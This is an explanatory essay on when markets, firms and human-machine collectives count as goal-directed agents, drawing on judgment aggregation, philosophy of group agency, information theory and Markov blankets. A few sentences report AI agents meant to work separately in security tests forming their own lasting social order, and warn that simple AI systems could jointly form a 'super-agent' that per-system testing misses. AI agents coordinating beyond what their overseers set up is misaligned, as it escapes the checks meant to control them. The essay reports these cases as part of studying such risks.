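# Measuring goal-directedness and capability in human-machine collectives

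## What it would mean for a market or platform to be an agent

A collective consists of several people, machines or both whose actions affect one another and produce joint outcomes. In a human-machine collective, such as a stock exchange with trading programs or a laboratory that hands part of its work to AI, both people and software make decisions that affect the outcome. People often talk about such collectives the way they talk about a person, saying that the market wants lower interest rates or that the platform is trying to keep its users scrolling. Researchers who study goal-directedness and capability in collectives ask when such a statement can be tested and how to measure what a collective can achieve. Philosophers have long argued over whether a group can be an agent in its own right. Most of the measurement methods come from economics, statistics and computer science.

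An online marketplace makes a good first case because its parts are so different. A company runs the site, sellers list goods, buyers search for them, a ranking algorithm orders the offers on the page, and pricing software changes many of the prices without a person reviewing each change. On Amazon, independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales, according to Amazon's *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2026). Amazon itself supplies some of the software these sellers use, including Seller Assistant, an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps to carry out a task). *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) reports that it has hundreds of thousands of active users, who accept its recommendations over 90% of the time (a company figure that covers all its advice, not only advice on prices). Sellers can now also set it to monitor competing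 prices around the clock and adjust their own prices within limits they choose.

Suppose the price of kettles on such a site rises by 10% in three months. The buyers presumably did not want that. Each seller may have wanted only a better margin on its own kettles, and the pricing software applied whatever rule or training it had. The company may have wanted more commission, or may not have noticed the rise. One could also say that the marketplace as a whole "wanted" higher prices, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence for that.

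Amazon the company is the easiest candidate for an agent. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes an organisation from outside as a single actor that uses resources to reach its goals, and from inside as an arrangement of roles that employees, business units and partners fill. The marketplace is different from the company, because most of its sellers do not work for Amazon and they compete with one another.

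### Four questions

Asking whether the marketplace is an agent conflates four questions: what belongs to the system, whether its parts form a unit, whether it pursues a goal, and how capable it is.

The boundary of a market or platform is partly a matter of choice. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, notes that someone may call a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp a "workplace", though only that person's convenience unites them. One can similarly argue over whether a marketplace includes the delivery firms, or the rival stores whose prices the software tracks. The problem is more acute for software because it is so easy to copy. Seventeen instances of the AI model Claude working on something together might be counted as one agent or as seventeen. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concedes that such swarms are hard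 to count.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, suggests a test for whether a set of parts is a unit rather than an arbitrary grouping: every part should make every other part more probable. A living organism passes because half of one is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also pass, as Biehl notes, but they are not agents. A marketplace may pass to some extent, since sellers attract buyers and buyers attract sellers, but that would not show whether it has goals.

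Goal-directedness and capability can just as easily occur separately. Goal-directedness is how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal. Capability is how well a system performs over a stated range of tasks with stated resources. A thermostat is strongly goal-directed but has very little capability. If someone opens a window in winter, it runs the heating for longer, but it can do nothing except keep the room at 20 degrees. A library's collection is very useful but doesn't pursue any goal.

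A crowd leaving a stadium differs from both. Everyone heads for their own car or train, which causes a crush at the north gate that nobody chose. If the stewards open a second gate, the crush goes away and nothing in the crowd works to bring it back, whereas the thermostat counteracts the effect of an open window on the room's temperature.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier work on AI for often equating goal-directedness with task performance. They instead measured how far a language model uses the abilities it has. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. A model that is bad at measuring will build a worse tower, but it can still count as fully goal-directed if it makes full use of the abilities it has. Most of the models they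 tested in spring 2025 were able to measure well but did not do so when measuring was one step in a larger task.

A marketplace could be extremely capable, matching hundreds of millions of buyers with goods, and have no goal at all. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar point about AI. It compares large models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, and calls it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. The comparison with a library seems to me too loose for software that continuously monitors and changes prices, even if it fits the underlying model.

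### Policies, utilities and interventions

A small invented example can introduce the few technical terms needed to test for a goal. A kettle seller has one rival. Each kettle costs the seller £15, and its pricing software can charge either £20 or £24. The seller sells 10 kettles a day when both charge £20 and 9 when both charge £24. It sells 14 when it charges £20 and the rival charges £24, and 3 when those prices are reversed.

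The software's policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Here it might be to match the rival's price with probability 0.95 and charge the other price with probability 0.05. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically to express the goal an observer attributes to a system; daily profit is the obvious candidate here. A causal model describes which variables influence which, precisely enough to predict the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the system made to see how the rest responds. In this case, the rival's price influences the software's price, the two prices determine sales, and sales, price and unit cost determine profit.

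| Unit cost | Rival charges | Daily profit at £20 | Daily profit at £24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £15 | £20 | £50 | £27 |
| £15 | £24 | £70 | £81 |
| £19 | £20 | £10 | £15 |
| £19 | £24 | £14 | £45 |

While a kettle costs the seller £15, matching the rival's price is always more profitable, so the software's behaviour fits equally well the hypothesis that it pursues profit and the hypothesis that it copies the rival without regard to profit. An observer could watch for a year without telling which is true. If the unit cost rises to £19 and the new figure is entered in the software, £24 becomes the more profitable price whatever the rival does. Software that pursues profit will then move to £24, while software that copies will still charge £20 whenever the rival does.

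This is a problem for the dualism between goals and actions that Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe in *Aligned with Whom*, in which one can work out an agent's actions from its goals and infer its goals from its actions. In the example, one can work out the actions from the goals well enough, but inferring goals takes more than observing behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) cites the general result that behaviour does not usually determine a single utility function. Korinek and Balwit add that some people's behaviour may fit no utility function at all, because their aims conflict and change over time.

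One can try the same sort of test on the whole marketplace. Suppose the operator blocks the mechanism that raised kettle prices. If prices fall and stay down, the rise was like the crush at the north gate. If they rise again through another mechanism, and again after the operator blocks that one, it starts to be informative to treat high prices as an as-if objective, a quantity that the system's behaviour maximises even if no member wants it.

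### Behavioural and structural accounts

Behavioural accounts of agency require only that treating a system as an agent predicts what it does, an idea close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Korinek and Balwit apply the word "agent" whenever it is useful to describe something as pursuing goals. A rock will rarely qualify. A walking robot qualifies while it is operating but not once it has been recycled for scrap, and a business qualifies if the aim of earning profits helps to predict its conduct. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the approach to groups by treating their joint actions as rational and goal-directed and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct. The test is convenient because it doesn't require looking inside the system, and it works for people, software and a mixture of the two.

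This definition may count too many things as agents, because anything behaves optimally under a utility function that ranks every outcome the same. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a description is never wrong only because it predicts nothing. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something whose policy changes when its circumstances change, which excludes a rock.

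*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to treating behaviour as the only evidence for agency. Doing so defines agency as behaviour, so two systems that act alike get the same label even if quite different processes produce their actions.

Structural accounts require an agent to have certain internal states. The philosopher Christian List defines an agent as an entity with states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) adopts his definition as the most systematic recent account of collectives. Under this definition, a group agent is a collective that itself has goals, forms a view of its situation, and acts on both. List and Philip Pettit have worked out conditions for this.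 The idea is close to the standard theory in the philosophy of action, which explains intentional action by the agent's mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agency*).

A company plausibly meets List's definition of an agent. Its accounts and forecasts describe its situation, its budget and targets set out its goals, and its managers act on them. The marketplace around the company is a harder case. Prices and customer ratings carry information about the world, but the marketplace has no obvious equivalent of preferences. The closest thing is the ranking formula, but that belongs to the company.

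The structural and behavioural accounts are less distinct than this suggests. The philosopher David Strohmaier divides theories of group agency into functionalism, which looks to the group's inner workings, and interpretivism, and counts List and Pettit as interpretivists. Someone can accept List's definition in full and still hold that a group has a belief if and only if attributing that belief makes good sense of what the group does. On that reading, the structural account needs no more evidence than the behavioural one.

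Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. Observers can rarely tell from behaviour how finely to specify a goal, for instance whether a tennis player wants to win or to win within a certain number of minutes. Looking inside an AI model means training a detector on examples that somebody has already classed as goal-directed. They conclude that any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but two observers who agree on the utility function and the range of situations, as with the kettles, can still check the same prediction, and one of them can turn out to be wrong. Their other objection is a bigger problem for studying collectives. The causal measure they examine assumes a single agent in an environment that does not react strategically, and the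 calculations grow very fast once several agents respond to each other, as nearly everyone in a marketplace does.

### What depends on the answer

A wrong answer about whether a market or platform is an agent leads to bad predictions. Commentators who write that the Dow "fought its way upward" describe a share index as if it had a goal. Columbia Business School's *When Talking Stocks, Mind Your Metaphors* summarises research by Michael Morris, Daniel Ames and their colleagues, who found that such language leads investors to expect the trend to continue. The answer also affects where to intervene. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has sued Amazon together with 22 states over what it calls a secret surcharge on advertising. Amazon (2026) rejects the claim and says that advertisers' cost per click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. If the allegation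 is true, one company set the rule and can change it. An older FTC case against Amazon is scheduled for trial on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). As Shepardson reports, the FTC alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie picked out products on which other stores would follow a price rise, and that this cost shoppers more than a billion dollars. Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" a tool it dropped years ago. If the FTC is right, the high prices also depended on the other stores, so a remedy that treats Amazon as the only agent might miss part of the mechanism.

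Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone, in which case testing each system separately would not reveal the danger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that group agents made of AI could arise by design, as fully automated corporations, or without planning, from the market for AI services. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately during security tests formed a lasting social order with its own roles and conventions. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, judges this order to be more than a statistical aggregate but less than a corporate agent.

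## When a group of people counts as an agent

Most philosophical work on group agents either builds on or attacks the theory of Christian List and Philip Pettit. They apply List's definition of an agent to groups, so a group must represent the world, have goals and act on both. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) illustrates the definition with a robot whose only goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. When it scans the table and finds a bottle on its side, it rolls to the bottle and stands it up. A sunflower that turns to follow the sun does not qualify, because it adapts only to changes in the sun's angle. An agent must pursue its goals in more varied circumstances. It must also be fairly rational over time, meaning that its beliefs usually fit the evidence and its actions would usually serve its goals if those beliefs were true.

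Being rational is harder for a group than for a person, because a group that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself even if none of its members does.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three directors of a kettle company have to judge whether a new model will sell (p), whether the factory can have it ready by spring (q), and whether both are true, in which case they will launch it.

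| | p: it will sell | q: it can be ready by spring | p and q: launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of a board can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even when each director is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace the problem to legal scholars, who noticed that most judges can find that a contract was valid, and most that the defendant breached it, while most also find the defendant not liable. In a more extreme case from the same paper, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard is effective and two think the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises,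 so all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem is about groups of at least two people who judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". It concerns rules that turn the members' judgments into the group's and meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
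- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

"Rational" here means complete (accepting each proposition or its negation), consistent (never accepting both) and deductively closed (accepting every proposition on the agenda that follows from those accepted). The theorem is that no rule meeting all three conditions always gives the group rational judgments.

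For three members, the table above proves the result. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two directors accept p, two accept q and two accept the negation of "p and q", so all three propositions must get the same verdict. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies the rejected p. The same problem arises in larger odd groups when one member accepts only p, one accepts only q, and those who accept both outnumber those who accept neither by one. In an even group, if half the members accept "p and q" and half accept its negation, the group must accept both or reject both.

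A group can therefore guarantee rational judgments only by giving something up. It can keep majority voting and hope that its members can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. In an odd-sized group, the majority's judgments then match those of the person in the middle. It can hand the decision to one person. It can also give up completeness and accept a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, where k is the number of propositions. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and they cannot contradict each other. With three propositions and three directors, this rule requires unanimity, so the kettle firm would not reach a decision on any of them.

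Many groups give up systematicity instead. If the directors vote only on p and q and derive the rest, the firm launches the kettle although two of the three oppose it. Under the same procedure, the employees' company makes a sacrifice that nobody in it supports. Pettit describes a more flexible version, in which members vote on each issue as it comes up, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to drop if there is a contradiction.

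The problem also depends on which propositions the group votes on. If the directors voted on p and q and never had to combine them, their majority judgments could not contradict each other. Dietrich and List (2009) work out in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* which sets of propositions, in general, allow a group to decide one proposition at a time under conditions such as anonymity.

### From the theorem to a group mind

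List and Pettit argue from the theorem that a group agent has attitudes of its own. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A group agent needs consistent judgments, and it needs a judgment on most of the issues it faces.
2. Its members may disagree in more or less any way.
3. By the theorem, such a group must either give some members more weight than others or break systematicity.
4. If one member has all the weight, the group is only that person's instrument. A real group agent therefore breaks systematicity.
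5. So its judgment on some propositions is not a function of its members' judgments on those propositions.
6. So one cannot explain or predict the group's conduct at the level of its members.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, tested the theorem's conditions on the International Accounting Standards Board, which sets rules that over a hundred countries have adopted. They drew on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor.

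The board was not always consistent. It withdrew a revised standard after critics noticed that its definition of a liability conflicted with the board's conceptual framework, but another standard with a very similar definition stayed in print. A group can evidently tolerate a contradiction for years. But the withdrawal also suggests that contradictions become harder to maintain once somebody points them out, which is arguably true of most people too. Alexander and Morley themselves accept consistency as a reasonable demand on groups.

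The assumption of unrestricted disagreement fits this case less well. Two men chose all fourteen of the first board members, largely because they were like-minded. The board still split sharply over fair value accounting, which values assets and liabilities at current market prices. But such a split need not produce the dilemma, because if the members of each camp agree with one another on everything, majority voting adopts the larger camp's judgments.

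Members also had unequal influence. The fair value camp dominated discussions because it included forceful personalities and many of its opponents were not native English speakers. Some board members wrote text for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the standards independently.

Unequal influence does not solve the problem for a proposition-by-proposition rule, however. If a systematic rule works for every combination of judgments, always gives rational results and never overrides a unanimous group, then the group always copies one person's judgments. To see why, call a set of members decisive if the group accepts whatever exactly those members accept. The overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive, because if one set accepts p and the other accepts q, the group has to accept "p and q", which only the overlap accepts. If the group is divided in two, exactly one part is decisive,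 because one part can accept "p and q" while the other accepts its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of these. The smallest decisive set therefore has one member, the person whose judgments the group copies. If it had several, either one of them alone or the rest would form a smaller decisive set. Step 4 therefore holds up better than the board's uneven discussions might suggest, as long as members can disagree in any way.

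The last step is the weak point. In 1995 the international body of stock-market regulators demanded that the board's predecessor produce a set of core standards within three years, including one on financial instruments. The predecessor stood to lose its authority if it didn't. It copied much of an American standard almost word for word and approved the result after very little discussion of the details. Its decision did not depend on what members thought of the standard's parts, so systematicity failed, but what they believed and wanted easily explains the decision. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) goes further and calls List and Pettit's core argument invalid.

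The argument up to step 5 seems sound for groups whose members disagree widely. *Group Agency and Supervenience* states that result in a form even a sceptic could accept: a rational group's judgment on one proposition must depend on its members' judgments across many propositions. You can predict what the kettle firm will do from the directors' views on p and q and the voting procedure, but not from a poll of their opinions about the launch.

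Even that assumes the directors vote honestly. Suppose Director B mainly wants to stop the launch and knows that the firm will derive its decision from the votes on p and q. B can vote against p despite believing it. The firm then rejects p, which two of its three directors believe, and does not launch. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, disputes List and Pettit's view that group agents are real. In an earlier paper on strategic interaction, Moen argued that when groups form false beliefs, treating them as agents does not help explain or predict what they do. To explain or predict the kettle firm's decision, one would have to know what B wanted.

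### How to tell

According to Pettit's *How to tell if a group is an agent*, in practice only evidence of interpersonal interaction, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent, though other evidence may count for a single person. The groups people recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments.

Pettit explains why groups are good at committing themselves. The members authorise a voice, which may be a spokesperson or a voting procedure, and its declarations settle what the group believes and intends. A person who fails to do what they said they intended can claim they misjudged their own mind, but a firm can't, because its declaration created the intention. A firm can also pledge not to change its mind when keeping its word is valuable enough.

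This criterion works well for a firm that promises a retailer 5,000 kettles by March and delivers them after all three directors have left. It is less reliable for a sole trader who writes "we" on a website, so the interaction has to show more than that someone replies to messages. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) relies more on prediction. He treats success in predicting what a group does by viewing it as an agent as good evidence that the group has the required states, but not as what makes it an agent. This view fits badly with Strohmaier's classification of List as an interpretivist.

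### Joint commitment and interlocking intentions

Margaret Gilbert's account requires much less organisation. Two people out for a walk together are enough to form what Gilbert calls a plural subject. Each has made clear that they are ready to walk as a pair, and on Gilbert's account this creates a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone. If one leaves without a word, the other has standing to object. People can also commit themselves jointly to a belief, as when a committee stands by a report with which no member fully agrees. So Gilbert, like List and Pettit, allows for group beliefs that no member holds, but does not need a theorem to reach that conclusion.

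Michael Bratman explains shared intention in terms of individual plans. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that the other's intention help bring this about, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If two people each plan to take the other to New York in the boot of a car, they do not share an intention to go there together. The painters do share an intention, but Bratman's account does not count the pair as a third agent.

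Pettit uses Bratman's account to distinguish shared agency from group agency. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a child from the water act together. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A lifeboat crew has training and a chain of command that would determine what it did in such cases.

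Shared agency may also explain how group agents begin. In Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could do this without already being a group agent. On Bratman's account, they could do it as individuals with interlocking intentions, as friends do when they start a club.

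### The case against group agents

Robert Rupert objects that we don't need group minds to explain what a group does, because the members' minds, together with the speech, paper and software that carry information between them, already explain it. The kettle firm launched because A and B thought the kettle would sell, A and C thought it could be ready, and the rules told them to vote on those two questions. Adding that the firm believed it could sell the kettle names the outcome without explaining anything further. The accounting board is good evidence for this view, because its oddest decisions made sense once one knew who was in the room and what they were worried about. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, similarly argues that explaining how a group becomes irrational does not require a collective agent that holds beliefs.

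Kirk Ludwig objects to inferring that groups are agents from the way we talk. He analyses sentences that seem to describe a group's act so that the only agents are individuals. On his analysis, "The directors launched the kettle" means that there was one launch and that each director, and nobody else, was an agent of it. "The firm launched the kettle" is harder to analyse, because a firm keeps its name while its staff change. Ludwig treats it as a claim about whoever held the relevant roles at the time and the people they had authorised to act for them.

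Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, carries out a comparable reduction in formal logic. Write Eᵢφ for "i brings about φ" and Aᵢφ for "i tries to bring about φ". Then i successfully helps j to achieve φ when

Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ

which means that i ensures that φ comes about if j tries, and j does try. "The two of them bring about φ" then means that at least one of them successfully helps the other. For a larger group, such as three people lifting a piano, the logic applies the same idea to its subgroups until only claims about individuals remain. This covers what groups do and try to do. It has no operator for belief, so it cannot translate "the firm believes p".

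Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, criticises the inference that a group agent is real because it is useful to describe one. Spiegel prefers the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account, in which people first learned to coordinate on a common goal, such as hunting an antelope, and later to follow norms shared across a whole culture. In that account, "we" is shorthand for individuals who have synchronised their intentions. List and Pettit argue that it is often simpler to describe a collective as one agent, but Spiegel replies that a simpler description does not bring anything into existence. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a statistical treatment of every particle, but they reduce to it. Spiegel also disputes what follows from the theorem. If no acceptable rule yields a consistent group view, one could conclude that the members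 failed to form one, or relax the conditions for an acceptable rule. Spiegel thinks List and Pettit find a group mind there only because they assume that groups relate to their members as minds relate to brains.

List had set out the main reply five years earlier. Economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by modelling them as rational agents. If they cannot explain it any other way, that is a provisional reason to think the agency is real. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour cannot be explained without treating them as agents, so it excludes the pedestrians on a street and, in List's view, workers on strike. List and Pettit also describe the autonomy of group agents in terms of what one can work out from facts about the members, which is a weaker claim than Spiegel's talk of extra entities suggests.

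Spiegel's comparison with thermodynamics is only a weak objection to group agency. Physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles and still hold that gases have temperatures, and a firm might likewise be an agent even if its members fully explain its conduct. The sceptics have a stronger case when they deny that agent descriptions are indispensable, and part of that dispute is empirical. Pettit expects a group agent to keep adjusting its attitudes in the same way when its personnel change. If someone who knows only a firm's goals, accounts and procedures can predict its conduct equally well before and after the directors leave, the agent description captures a pattern that a list of the directors' opinions would miss. In their causal test, Jørgensen and colleagues also judge a group by whether such predictions come true.

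### Software as part of the group

The theorem applies whether or not the members are people. If three AI models vote on p, q and "p and q", the group's verdicts can contradict each other just as the directors' do, even if each model is consistent. List treats group agents as a special case of AI systems, with social "hardware" instead of electronic hardware, and expects technology to blur the line between the two.

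Group agents and AI systems also differ in how much they depend on people. A group agent is made up of people and can do nothing unless some of them act. People typically design and start an AI system, but it may then need little or no human input. A firm that hands some of its decisions to software falls in between, while the fully automated corporations described in *From AGI to ASI* would have no people left in decision-making roles.

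Software can perform the functions a group agent needs without being a member of the group. A sales forecast can represent the firm's situation, and a pricing program can act on the firm's profit target. Software could also check the recorded votes in Pettit's voting procedure for contradictions, which is a routine computation. A program that answers customers and accepts orders could even be part of how the firm communicates, as long as the firm treats the program's replies and commitments as its own.

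Deciding who or what counts as a member of the group is harder. In Pettit's account, human members have to go along with the group intentionally, if not always willingly. Someone who takes a job to avoid starvation can be a member, but someone who has no idea that their work contributes to what the group does cannot. A program that only matches a rival's price lacks this awareness, so it belongs to the firm in roughly the way a cash register does. An AI agent that works from the firm's plans, reports problems with them and changes its own work in response comes much closer to being a member. Whether it foresees its contribution in Pettit's sense depends on how one interprets its internal states, but the firm can be an agent either way.

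The accounts differ on whether the kettle firm counts as an agent, whether the online marketplace where it sells does, and whether the firm does after software has taken over its forecasting and pricing.

| Account | Kettle firm | Marketplace | Firm run partly by software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List and Pettit | Agent, if its procedures keep its judgments consistent and it acts on them | No procedure for forming common judgments or goals | Agent on the same terms |
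| Pettit, interaction | Makes and keeps contracts | Only the operator and the traders do | Agent, if it stands by its software's commitments |
| Gilbert | Plural subject, if its people are jointly committed | At most the two parties to a deal | The people, plus any software able to commit itself |
| Bratman | Shared intentions among those who plan together | None across the whole market | The same, with software as a tool unless it has intentions about the others' intentions |
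| Rupert | The members' minds explain it | The traders' minds explain it | Minds and programs together explain it |
| Ludwig | People acting in roles | Many separate acts | People in roles, using software or acting beside it |
| Spiegel | Synchronised individuals | Individuals with separate aims, like people running to the same shelter in a storm | Synchronised individuals with better tools |

None of them counts the marketplace as an agent, but Pettit's reason for excluding such cases is questionable. He accepts that ants and bees form group agents without any member intentionally going along, but assumes that people never do, because people see what they do as actions they are responsible for and not as reflexes. But a seller can set every price deliberately without knowing what pattern all the prices form. The fact that each person acts intentionally does not rule out the group being organised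 like an insect colony, particularly where programs set many of the prices. Economists can sometimes treat all the buyers in a market as one representative consumer, but this describes their combined demand and does not attribute beliefs to the market.

Whether the partly automated firm still counts as a group of people acting as an agent depends largely on how far the directors have withdrawn. Pettit requires members only to accept that the organisation has more or less reliable procedures and that they themselves contribute to what it does. They need not understand it well. A director who lets a pricing agent work overnight within set limits easily meets that standard. If the directors stop setting limits and nobody else takes part in running the firm, it may still be an agent by List's three conditions, but it would be an AI system operating under a company's name, not a group of people.

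## Where a collective ends and whether its parts work as a unit

A firm's payroll shows who works for it, but not whether an outside supplier's pricing software is part of the collective that sets the firm's prices, and a marketplace has no payroll. Biologists face a similar problem with ant colonies, in which most workers never reproduce, and with viruses, which need a host cell's machinery to copy themselves. Some of their methods for finding a boundary need only a record of how things change over time, so in principle they also work for price data.

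### Units that predict their own future

These methods use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows X, their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Two separate coin tosses have a mutual information of 0 bits. A coin toss and a photograph of the result have 1 bit.

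Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose that an individual is a set of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Let Sₙ be the state of a candidate individual at one moment and Eₙ the state of its surroundings. What the two together reveal about the candidate's next state has two components:

I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

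Information about a candidate's next state can be split into what its present state provides, which Krakauer and colleagues call organismal individuality, and what its surroundings add. If the surroundings' contribution is counted first, the remainder is I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), the information that the candidate carries about its own future beyond what its surroundings supply. They call this colonial individuality.

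The two measures can differ a lot. If a shop always charges yesterday's wholesale cost, and that cost rarely changes, today's price is a good guide to tomorrow's, so organismal individuality is high. But today's cost alone determines tomorrow's price, so colonial individuality is zero. The measures' names are less settled than their formulas. In an earlier version, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expected the organismal measure minus the colonial one to distinguish a colony, but by 2020 they used the colonial measure itself.

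The method can find a unit larger than one firm, as in the case of two kettle sellers whose programs copy each other's prices. Suppose each program tosses a coin to start at £20 or £24, then each day charges what the other charged the day before. Across many such pairs, one program's price today doesn't help predict its own price tomorrow, but today's two prices together determine both of tomorrow's.

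| What counts as the system | What its prices reveal about its next prices | What its surroundings add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both programs | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Both programs, plus an unrelated shop that tossed a coin for its price and kept it | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The third shop raises the score even though it is unrelated to the other two. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their individuality measures falls as variables are added, so finding a precise boundary requires choosing a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the theory to simulated species, describes an individual as a subsystem that any addition makes less predictable. Without a penalty, no subsystem can meet that condition under these measures. The number of possible boundaries to search is also enormous.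 *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and its surroundings, which is over a million for 20 sellers and about 10³⁰ for 100.

The answer also depends on how often one takes measurements, a choice that Krakauer and colleagues call critical. An observer who records the copying programs' prices only every second day sees each program charge the same price every time, because two swaps cancel out. Each program's future prices can then be predicted perfectly from its own past prices, so it looks like a self-contained unit.

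Identical copies of software create a further problem, because the information in their content can't distinguish them. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) notes this and instead measures how separate two individuals are by the information they share under interventions. This would help with the seventeen instances of Claude, since an experimenter could change what one instance is working on and see whether the others change too.

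### Markov blankets

Another way to draw a boundary is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once one knows the state of the blanket, the inside reveals nothing more about the outside. If μ is the inside, η the outside and b the blanket, then

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the example of a brain, whose blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles. For the kettle firm, the blanket might be the prices it posts and the orders it receives. Someone who knew those prices and orders would then learn nothing more about what shoppers want by reading the minutes of the directors' meetings.

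The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for networks in which arrows show which variables depend on which. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) extend this to collectives, arguing that many systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket. If that is right, one could look for a firm's blanket around its people and software in the same way as an organism's around its cells.

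In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) accept blankets as a property of a scientist's model but object to inferring physical boundaries in the world from them. Their objection drew several replies. Their example is the knee-jerk reflex, in which both the patient's brain and the doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. In a network of these causes, the patient's motor command and the hammer are both parents of the same child, the spinal neurons' activity, so the hammer falls within the motor command's blanket. Yet nobody would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. By the same rule, if cold weather and a seller's price both affect kettle sales, the weather belongs to the blanket around the price.

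Bruineberg and colleagues also object that one has to decide what is inside before finding the blanket. In a well-known simulation by Friston, particles in a fluid formed a clump with what looked like a membrane around it. Friston got this result by taking the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and counting only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on each other.

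In reply, Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, says that blankets were only ever meant as scientific models of boundaries, which researchers can test and improve like any other model. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. Ramstead's reply seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that made blankets attractive for deciding what belongs to a collective. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, concede that a blanket gives only one possible way to divide a system in two.

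Beck and Ramstead's algorithm makes progress on the practical problem of tracking an object whose parts change. It labels each part of a system as inside the object, on its boundary or outside it, and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled a burning fuse, in which the flame keeps moving on to new material. A method for collectives needs this ability because a firm persists while its staff come and go. However, Beck and Ramstead tested their algorithm only on simple physical systems and a simulated cell.

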